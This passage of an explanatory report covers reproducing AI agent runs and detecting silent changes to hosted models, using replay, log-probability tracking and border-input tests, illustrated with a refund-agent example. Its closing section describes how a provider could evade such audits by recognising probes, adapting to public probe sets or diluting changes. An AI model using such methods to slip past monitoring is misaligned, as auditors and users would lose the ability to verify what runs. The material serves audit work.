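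Change notices report some changes that pinning does not cover. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT even if they seemed subtle. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational without changing its name. The API changelog also includes changes to the serving stack. In February, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster with unchanged weights.

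A good notice can save an auditor a lot of work. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced a fix for a bug in how both models processed images and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. If the refund agent used GPT-6 Luna to judge photos of damaged goods, the same photo of the cracked coffee machine could have led to a refusal on 23 September and a refund on 26 September. From the notice, the assessor would know to repeat her tests on claims with photos, and the shop would know to review refusals from those first three days.

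A provider can announce only the faults it knows about. Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August 2025, and the company published its explanation in mid-September. A late notice is still useful if the shop's log records the time of every call, because the auditor can then mark the decisions that may have been affected.

Pinned versions also expire. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two of its research models, including their dated versions, on 23 July. If an assessor had certified an agent in March that was built on one of them, anyone could have repeated her tests on that model for about four months.

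## Whether an agent run can be repeated

While a provider still offers the model an assessor tested, other people can try to repeat her work, but they may mean different things by "repeat". Exact repetition means sending the same input to the same system and getting the same output, word for word. Reproducing a conclusion means running new tests and reaching the same finding, such as that the agent refuses about 4% of honest claims, even if the results for individual claims differ. Replaying a run means executing the orchestration code again on the model's stored replies, without calling the model.

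The usual scientific terms for repeating a study apply only to its conclusions. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) uses the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions. A result is reproducible if another team can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if they can obtain it with their own. Neither term requires identical text, and researchers use both inconsistently.

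The ombudsman investigating the refused coffee machine claim would like exact repetition, to watch the same refusal happen again. A regulator who doubts the March refusal rate only needs to reproduce a conclusion. Replay suits the insurer because its questions are about the code.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model calculates a score z(i) for every token i in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

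P(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. Suppose the model has reached the word that decides the coffee machine claim, and it gives "refund" a score of 2, "refuse" a score of 1 and every other token a very low score. At a temperature of 1, the server picks "refuse" 27% of the time. At 0.5, it picks "refuse" 12% of the time, and at zero it always picks "refund", the token with the highest score.

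Temperature zero should make the model repeatable, but the scores it gives possible next tokens can vary between identical requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the most likely next tokens kept fluctuating. A fixed seed doesn't help, because it repeats only the random draws. Some current models may not accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

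*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round each sum, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

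A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. A busier server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. If "refund" and "refuse" are almost tied, a claim that succeeds when the server is quiet could fail when it is busy. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no customer can see or control what the others send.

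A different chip type or software version can also change the results, and Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider is likely to route successive requests to different processors.

Thinking Machines tested how much batching matters by sending an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

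This repeatability makes the model slower. With a smaller model on one processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The researchers had not tried hard to optimise their version, so the gap could shrink, but a provider that needs 60% more computing time per request would have to charge someone for it. Only the provider can make this change. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machine has an easier option, since *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed gives exactly the same output each time.

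### How small differences compound

Suppose each step of a rerun matches the original with probability q, given that all earlier steps matched. A run of n steps then matches throughout with probability qⁿ. If q is 0.99, the four model calls of the coffee machine claim all match 96% of the time, but a 50-step run matches only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). For a 50-step run to match 95% of the time, q would have to be about 0.999.

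In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured where real runs of the same task diverge. They ran three open-weight models under two programs and two temperature settings, ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. Reruns typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For one model, DeepSWE, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

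In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. Under one of the programs, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, although another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both. An auditor who sets the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable may therefore measure a different agent from the one customers use.

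Some differences between runs don't matter. "New York City" is as good an answer as "Queens, New York", and two refund runs with differently worded emails could still pay the same amount. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore measures how often a rerun takes the same actions, which is more useful for most audits than checking whether the text is identical.

### Replaying a recorded run

Replay avoids the model's randomness by leaving the model out:

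1. During the original run, a recorder saves every model reply, tool result and staff decision, along with the input that led to it.
2. Later, the auditor starts the same code with the same customer message.
3. Whenever the code calls the model or a tool, the recorder returns the stored answer, so nothing reaches the provider or the payment service.
4. The auditor compares the code's actions with those in the log.

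When the auditor replays the coffee machine run, the published code should pause for approval at the model's second stored reply, which requests a $240 refund. If it doesn't, either the shop was running different code or the log is wrong. If it does, she knows exactly how this code handles those replies, but not how today's model would answer the customer. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a successful strict replay as "a proof that the run is reproducible", but the replay proves this only for the code.

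Even the agent's code may behave differently in a replay if the recorder fails to store one of its inputs. Suppose the refund agent calculates the days since delivery from the computer's clock. The result would be four days in the original run but about 180 in a replay six months later. The recorder therefore has to store the clock reading as well.

If a code change alters the model's input, the stored replies no longer match that input. For example, if the shop adds a sentence to its prompt, the stored replies are still responses to the old prompt. The system in *The Log is the Agent* detects this by storing each reply under a hash of the whole request, including the prompt, the tool descriptions and the model's name. If any of these changes, the hash changes too, and the code finds no stored reply.

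*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses a looser check. Its recorder returns the stored replies in order and stops if the code makes more or fewer calls than before. Counting calls would not reveal an edited prompt, so the code could receive the old reply to a new prompt without warning.

Chawla and Koul mainly aim to test repairs. In one of their incidents, a tool issued a refund equal to the order's ID number, so order 5150, for example, would have produced a refund of $5,150. Their method replays the model's recorded request but runs the refund tool live, with new code. The test should fail with the faulty tool and pass once the tool has a cap on refunds. In all six incidents they tried, the test failed before the repair and passed after it.

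They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. Their tests caught 51, while a test that replayed every step caught none because it never ran the tools. None of the 141 alterations their tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them could not have been caught by any test built from those recordings. For instance, a test built from a recording of a $240 refund can't detect a change in the rule from "above $200" to "$200 or above". The incidents were short and used a simulated model, so this evidence concerns the method's logic more than its performance on real agents.

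Products also use the word "replay" loosely. *NovaFabric* (2026) lists five replay modes in its recorder, and only two rerun the agent's command. The "exact" mode merely reports whether a run meets certain conditions for repetition, such as a seed on every call.

An auditor who wants to test today's model needs a live rerun, but the first run may have changed the records the agent reads. If the shop has already refunded the coffee machine, for example, the order look-up will return a different result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends resetting such records between attempts and deciding in advance how to handle questions the agent did not ask in the original run.

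### Reproducing a rate

Someone who tests closed models could reply that identical runs don't matter. A pollster who repeats a survey expects similar percentages, not the same answers from the same people. Similarly, an agent's refusal rate can be stable even if its individual decisions vary.

This is a good reply, provided that the tester runs enough cases. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, ten runs of an unchanged agent on the same 500 tasks produced scores that differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and the worst. If σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run, the number of full runs that each of two agents needs is about

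n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a difference of 5 points takes two runs per agent, 2 points takes nine and 1 point takes 36. The last figure means 18,000 attempts at a task for each agent.

The consumer group can do a similar calculation for refusals. If p and q are the true refusal rates at two dates, each test needs about

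n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

separate claims. To tell 4% from 9%, about 380 claims at each date are enough. Telling 4% from 5% takes about 6,700.

Very different treatment of individuals can produce the same stable rate. The agent might refuse the same 4% of honest claims every time, or give every claim a 4% chance of refusal. In the second case, a dishonest shop that put one claim to the model ten times would get at least one refusal about a third of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). The group can distinguish the two patterns by running each claim several times. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with programming tasks. Under one program, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% all five times.

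Repeated runs can also help the ombudsman a little. If the agent refuses the coffee machine claim in 97 of 100 reruns, the original refusal was probably typical, provided the model hasn't changed. If it refuses in only three, either the customer was unlucky or the model has changed since.

### How often published results can be reproduced

Research papers provide the best evidence on whether findings about hosted models can be reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 articles from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those could be run. The researchers ran the experiments from each of the five up to 30 times and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of the new results. They partly reproduced two of the studies and could not reproduce the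 other three.

Some of the gaps between published and rerun results were large. One study reported that 79.9% of its translations of Python programs into other languages succeeded, but the reruns gave 46% to 55%. In another study, one measure of accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 runs with the same settings. The published figure of 75.2% counted as reproduced because it fell inside that range, but the range was wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

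These results weaken the pollster's reply, because Angermeir and colleagues compared whole sets of runs and still could not reproduce many of the published figures. The results don't show that pinned models drift, because most of the five studies had not fixed a dated model version in their code. Angermeir and colleagues often had to choose a version themselves, and a mismatch could come from that choice.

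Most failures happened before the model became an issue. Of the 85 articles, 35 came with no code or data and another 15 with too little to use. Among the 18 more promising ones, six lacked files, six had problems with software library versions, five had faulty code and five relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn (some had several of these problems). A real advantage of open code is that a developer who publishes the complete agent, with exact library versions, would avoid most of these problems. The developer could not stop a vendor from withdrawing a model, which is the only cause that Angermeir and colleagues consider specific to commercial models.

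A larger survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025), checked 640 papers for warning signs without rerunning anything and found only 13.3% free of reproducibility problems. Missing or vague version information affected 32.2% of the papers overall and 40.8% of those from 2025. The higher 2025 figure may partly reflect the sample, which drew on fewer venues in later years. But the share of papers that give settings such as temperature rose from 31.2% in 2023 to 57.8% in 2025, according to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025).

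Conferences award badges to papers whose materials pass a review, but the badges gave little assurance that the work could be repeated. Siddiq and colleagues found version problems in half of the badged papers from 2025. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the materials with a "reusable" badge did not meet its requirements a year later, and may never have met them.

### When the provider retires the model

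Once a provider shuts down a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat a run on it or reproduce a rate measured on it. An auditor can still replay a past run, because replay requires only the model's stored replies. Any new test has to use another model, so its result is a finding about that model.

Papers often reach readers shortly before the provider retires the model they used, or even afterwards. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. OpenAI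 set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models, and together these models account for more than 40% of all the mentions.

Some models disappear much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured 15 hosted models, finishing on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of them were gone.

Open weights reduce this risk, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cautions that developers can update or withdraw open models too, so someone must have saved the version the agent used. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. A regulator, though not an ordinary auditor, could perhaps ask the company to run one again.

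Retirement forces the shop to change models on a date the provider chooses. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied 3,933 recorded code changes that replaced retired models. An estimated 82% of genuine replacements came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had short notice periods, but only about 13% for an OpenAI interface that had a year's notice. Replacing that interface required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged developers to plan ahead. About 45% of the late changes appeared to be planned updates rather than repairs, with no mention of a fault.

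In 8% of the genuine replacements, the application broke without showing it, because its code turned the provider's error message into something that looked like a normal result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A refund agent written this way could tell every customer that it was unable to approve the claim, and the shop might not notice for weeks. An auditor can check for this fault in advance by reading the code that handles failed model calls.

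She can also run the old and new models on the same claims during the notice period, while both are available. Few developers seem to do this. Kim found that only 4.5% of the messages accompanying these code changes mentioned a test or evaluation suite.

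## Checking which model is running

When a provider announces that it is retiring a model, the shop knows when to test the replacement. If the provider changes the model without notice, an auditor has to look for the change in the agent's replies. One odd reply proves little, because even an unchanged model's replies vary, so she has to check whether the replies as a group differ from earlier ones.

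Checking whether a model's replies have changed is what statisticians call a two-sample problem. Let P be the distribution of replies to a set of test prompts in March, and Q the distribution in September. The auditor can't see P or Q, but she can collect a sample from each and test the hypothesis that P = Q. She sets the false alarm rate, usually at 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

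Suppose the agent wrongly refused 10% of honest claims in March and refuses 13% in September. By the earlier formula for comparing two refusal rates, an 80% chance of detecting this rise requires the consumer group to test about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

honest claims from each period. If each claim takes four calls to the model, as the coffee machine claim did, that is about 7,000 calls each time. The group could afford this once or twice a year, but not every hour. It should also use its own test claims, because a rise in the shop's logs could simply mean that customers sent different claims.

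Nobody outside the provider can query a model configuration once it has been replaced, so someone has to collect its replies while it is still in use. An assessor who certifies an agent should therefore store her prompts and the replies with the certificate.

A refusal rate depends only on whether each reply is a refusal. A test that uses more of the text, or the probabilities the model assigned to it, can detect a change with far fewer samples, but it may also detect changes that don't affect anyone's refund.

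### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Some users already believed GPT-4 had become less useful when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

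In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Some news reports had concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought many people had misread the study. Their reply, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) describes a flaw Narayanan and Kapoor found in the first version of the prime-number test, which used only prime numbers. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" to almost all of them. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. In a later summary, Narayanan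 and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence of lost capability, but agreed that behaviour had changed for certain prompts.

The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which a model that always answers "composite" scores 50%. Accuracy still fell on this corrected test. But the revised paper also contains good evidence for the critics' distinction. In March, GPT-4 followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it did not follow the instruction, and its answers averaged four characters. Its programs failed in June mainly because it had started to put formatting marks around them. With the marks removed, 70% passed, compared with 52% in March.

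Changes in a model's behaviour matter to an auditor even when its capability is intact, because the orchestration code sends the same prompt every day and depends on the format of the reply. Chen and colleagues also tested a LangChain agent that answered questions from Wikipedia. With GPT-4, its exact-match score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example from March, the model found the right answer but gave it in a format the agent's code couldn't read, so the agent returned an error message. A refund agent with this fault could refuse honest claims that its model had correctly approved.

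As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study compared two dated versions that OpenAI presented as different, so it doesn't show that a pinned version changed. To find a silent change, an auditor has to test the same model name repeatedly, so the cost of each test matters. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing the text of replies

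Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares whole replies and doesn't need to know which are correct. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. The distance between the two samples is then

D = (average similarity within March) + (average similarity within September) − 2 × (average similarity between March and September).

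Suppose the March replies to one prompt are "Refund approved today" and "Refund approved now", and the September replies are "Refund refused today" and "Refund refused now". Compared word by word, the two March replies match in two positions, and so do the two September replies. A March reply matches a September reply in 1.5 positions on average. D is therefore 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1. It would be about zero if nothing had changed. To check whether chance could explain a value of D, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled replies give a D at least as large.

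In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models altered in realistic ways, such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing time. The test could also detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It worked even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor may not have to guess what subject a provider fine-tuned its model on.

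Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024 (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave different replies from the weights Meta had published, though only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the output. One company's version of Llama 3 differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, but Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

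The shop's auditor has no published weights to check the model against, but she can compare the API's current replies with its replies from March. That would show whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the advertised model in March.

A single missing character can distort a count of matching positions. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* when they applied the test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service and it detected a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test detected a difference in only 21% of trials.

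The paper's own test needs only one reply from the service to each prompt. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model herself and collects, say, 100 replies to the same prompt. She scores every reply, including the service's, by how unlikely its words are under the trusted copy. The score is the average logarithm of each token's position in that copy's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. She then ranks the service's reply against the others. If it scores higher than 30 of the 100 reference replies, its rank is 0.30. When the service runs the same model, ranks over many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near one end, the service is running something else.

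The test sends each prompt only once and works with ordinary questions, so a provider would struggle to tell it apart from customers' traffic. Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced the model for only a fraction of requests, and averaged the detection rate over every fraction from none to all. For three models quantised to 4 bits per weight, their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than model equality testing in each case. Every test mostly failed to detect quantisation to 8 bits, with scores of 0.16 or less. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

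The rank-based test requires a local copy of the model, so the refund agent's auditor cannot use it unless the provider gives her one.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which compares features of the writing such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. This might suit someone worried about a change like GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But testing many features increases the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy is to divide the level by the number of tests, but this makes each test less likely to detect a real change.

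### Tracking log-probabilities

The cheapest method uses the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) that some APIs return with the text. These APIs list them for the five to 20 most likely candidates for each token of a reply, so a single token provides several measurements. The values vary between identical requests because of batching and hardware, so the auditor has to compare averages.

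The method of Chauvin and colleagues is to send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and repeat this N times in each period. Let a(i) be the average log-probability of token i in the first period and b(i) its average in the second. With k different tokens in the lists, the test statistic is

S = (1/k) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|.

A permutation test then tests whether S is larger than chance would produce. For example, a single token might have log-probabilities of −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 in March and −1.3, −1.4 and −1.5 in September. The averages are −1.0 and −1.4, so S is 0.4. If the model hadn't changed, the dates would be arbitrary labels, and any other division of the six numbers into two groups of three would have been just as likely. There are 20 such divisions, and only two of them (the real one and the same one with the dates swapped) give a difference of 0.4. The p-value is 2/20,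 or 10%, which isn't strong evidence that the model changed. With ten numbers from each period there are 184,756 divisions, and if every March number were again higher than every September number, the p-value would be about 0.001%.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They took five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some versions on between one and 512 real conversations. In others, they set a fraction of the weights to zero or added random noise to them. They then compared three methods on all 290 versions. The detection score in the table is the probability that a test of an altered model produces a larger statistic than a test of an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

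| Method | Detection score (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking isn't clearly more accurate overall, but it is far cheaper. The prices assume GPT-4.1's rates and that each prompt is sent once an hour. At that rate, a test with ten samples from each period needs 20 hours of data, and the auditor would learn of a change some hours after it happened.

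Log-probability tracking was also far more sensitive to some small changes. It could reliably detect when about one weight in 1,000 had been set to zero, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be zeroed and model equality testing needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less because it trains only a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. One of the methods listed for the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 belongs to the same family of techniques as LoRA.

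The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 23% returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Whether open or closed models change more often

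Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's samples with the previous day's and reported a change only if the statistic was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. The researchers asked four of the companies about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes may be trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers into text. Because the threshold was strict, the changes are unlikely to be due to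 chance, but the researchers probably missed smaller ones.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The table groups the providers by what they mainly serve.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined observation time | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 | 0.4 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 | 1.3 |
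| Seven companies serving open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 | 1.1 |

Across OpenAI, xAI and Azure, closed models had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. That is roughly a quarter of the rate for open-weight models, and it is evidence against the assumption, common among people who distrust closed models, that those are the ones that drift. The OpenAI result is the most reassuring for the shop. Its models with no suspected change included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which returned 129 different system fingerprints when Ristea and Mavroudis tested it the following year. The periods differ, but this fits the view that most new fingerprints reflect harmless differences between machines.

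However, the method works only where the API returns log-probabilities, and neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers. Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025 fell within the monitoring period, but the study couldn't have detected them. The study also covered only the API. Three times in 2025, xAI served a modified hidden prompt to people using Grok on X. It blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor that sends "x" to xAI's API might not detect any of them.

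The kind of company serving a model may matter more than whether the model's weights are open. Most of the open-weight endpoints belonged to hosting companies that compete to serve the same models cheaply, so they have a reason to keep adjusting their software and to quantise. OpenAI serves its own models, including dated versions that it presents as fixed.

So the evidence counts against the claim that closed models change more often, at least for those that return log-probabilities. It doesn't affect the argument that outsiders can't verify closed models. An auditor who suspects that a host has altered an open-weight model can download the published weights and compare the replies, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama, but she can compare a closed model only with its own earlier outputs.

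### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works without log-probabilities. The method searches for prompts, called border inputs, on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

When the temperature is low, a tie makes the model's choice extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose "refund" and "refuse" have equal scores, so the server picks each half the time. A small change to the model then raises the score of "refund" by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "refund" rises only from 50% to 50.2%, and an auditor would need a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. A prompt that used to get both answers now gets "refund" almost every time, and the auditor can see this from a handful of replies.

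The paper proves this in general. With two leading tokens, its measure of how easily a small change can be detected reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²,

where p is the probability of one of the tokens, d is how far the change moves the gap between their scores, and T is the temperature. With a tie, p stays at 0.5 however low the temperature, so the measure grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token has any lead at all, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T² and the measure falls to zero. An ordinary prompt is therefore almost useless at very low temperatures, because the model keeps giving the same answer after a small change.

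Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and fluctuations between identical requests make many near-ties close enough to count. To find them, an auditor sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. She then samples each remaining prompt 50 times as a reference. After that, each check needs only three replies to each of five prompts.

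This method reached a detection score of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, where hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best version of model equality testing scored 0.61, and raising its score to 0.88 cost $67 a year.

Chauvin says in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the method applies to basically any API that returns text. But in the published tests, the researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning. The endpoints covered 78 models from 34 providers but excluded expensive ones, so the results provide less evidence about the strongest closed models. The method failed on two endpoints because the API hid the reasoning trace, including the first token the model produced. The trace is also hidden for many closed models, so the refund agent's auditor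 would have to find out whether she can turn reasoning off. She would also need to be able to set a very low temperature.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days at the start of 2026 and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Two more, on other companies' DeepSeek endpoints, may reflect a similar replacement. The confirmed case shows that the method can detect a real change, though replacing the whole model is about the easiest kind to detect.

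### From an alarm to a conclusion about refunds

Suppose the auditor monitors the shop's model with border inputs, and in June the replies change. She now knows that something in the serving configuration is different, but the test can't show whether the provider retrained the model, edited a hidden prompt, installed new software on its machines or changed something else. Chauvin and colleagues accept this because any lasting change can make research harder to reproduce. A regulator, however, can't withdraw a certificate just because a model now gives a different answer to the letter "x".

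Distance between replies is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Gao and colleagues found that the distances they measured explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. In several cases the replies were far apart but the accuracy was similar, often because both versions were wrong in different ways. Conversely, a change that made a refund agent's model slightly stricter about photos of damage could noticeably raise the refusal rate while leaving most of the model's text the same.

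The consumer group should run a cheap test all the time and the more expensive full test when the cheap one raises an alarm. After the June alarm, it would run its 1,770 honest claims again. If the refusal rate had stayed at 10%, the shop could keep its certificate with a note of the date. The group should still repeat the full test occasionally without an alarm, because the cheap test can miss some changes. For example, a provider could shorten its model's replies at busy times without affecting the first token.

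An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an unchanged model, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold. That makes small changes harder to detect, and an auditor who gets no alarm can conclude only that there was probably no large, general change.

The tests described so far check whether a model has changed. An auditor who suspects that the provider has substituted another company's model can also try to identify it. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that uses eight specially written questions to distinguish between 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. Such tools are designed to ignore small differences, so they would be little help in detecting an update to the same model.

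### Changes that avoid detection

Random probes are bad at finding rare changes. If a change affects 0.05% of requests, the probability that 1,000 random probes all miss it is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The auditor would need about 6,000 probes for a 95% chance that at least one was affected, and one altered reply among 6,000 would be hard to notice. If the change depends on the subject, as the Fable 5 safeguard did, probes about other subjects will never trigger it, however many the auditor sends.

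A provider that wants to hide a change could recognise the auditor's probes and send them to the old model. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this risks creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is plausible for a large company with much to lose, but it relies on the provider's incentives, and the test itself provides no protection against such rerouting.

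Ordinary-looking probes are harder to recognise. The rank-based test uses real users' questions, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also describes monitoring with natural-language prompts. The shop can make its probes look ordinary by sending realistic claims through its own account, mixed with its customers' messages. It should test through its own account anyway, since a provider may treat accounts differently, and a monitor on OpenRouter wouldn't show what the shop gets.

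Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the probes into a public set, so that others can repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the public probes show no change but the private ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They accept that no set of probes can catch a provider that has prepared its model for those probes.

Diluting the change is even simpler, and the provider can do it without knowing what the probes are. Zhu and colleagues report that 2025 research by Cai, Shi and others showed that providers can escape detection by quantising a model or by substituting another one for a random share of requests. Ristea and Mavroudis say the same research concluded that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitution.

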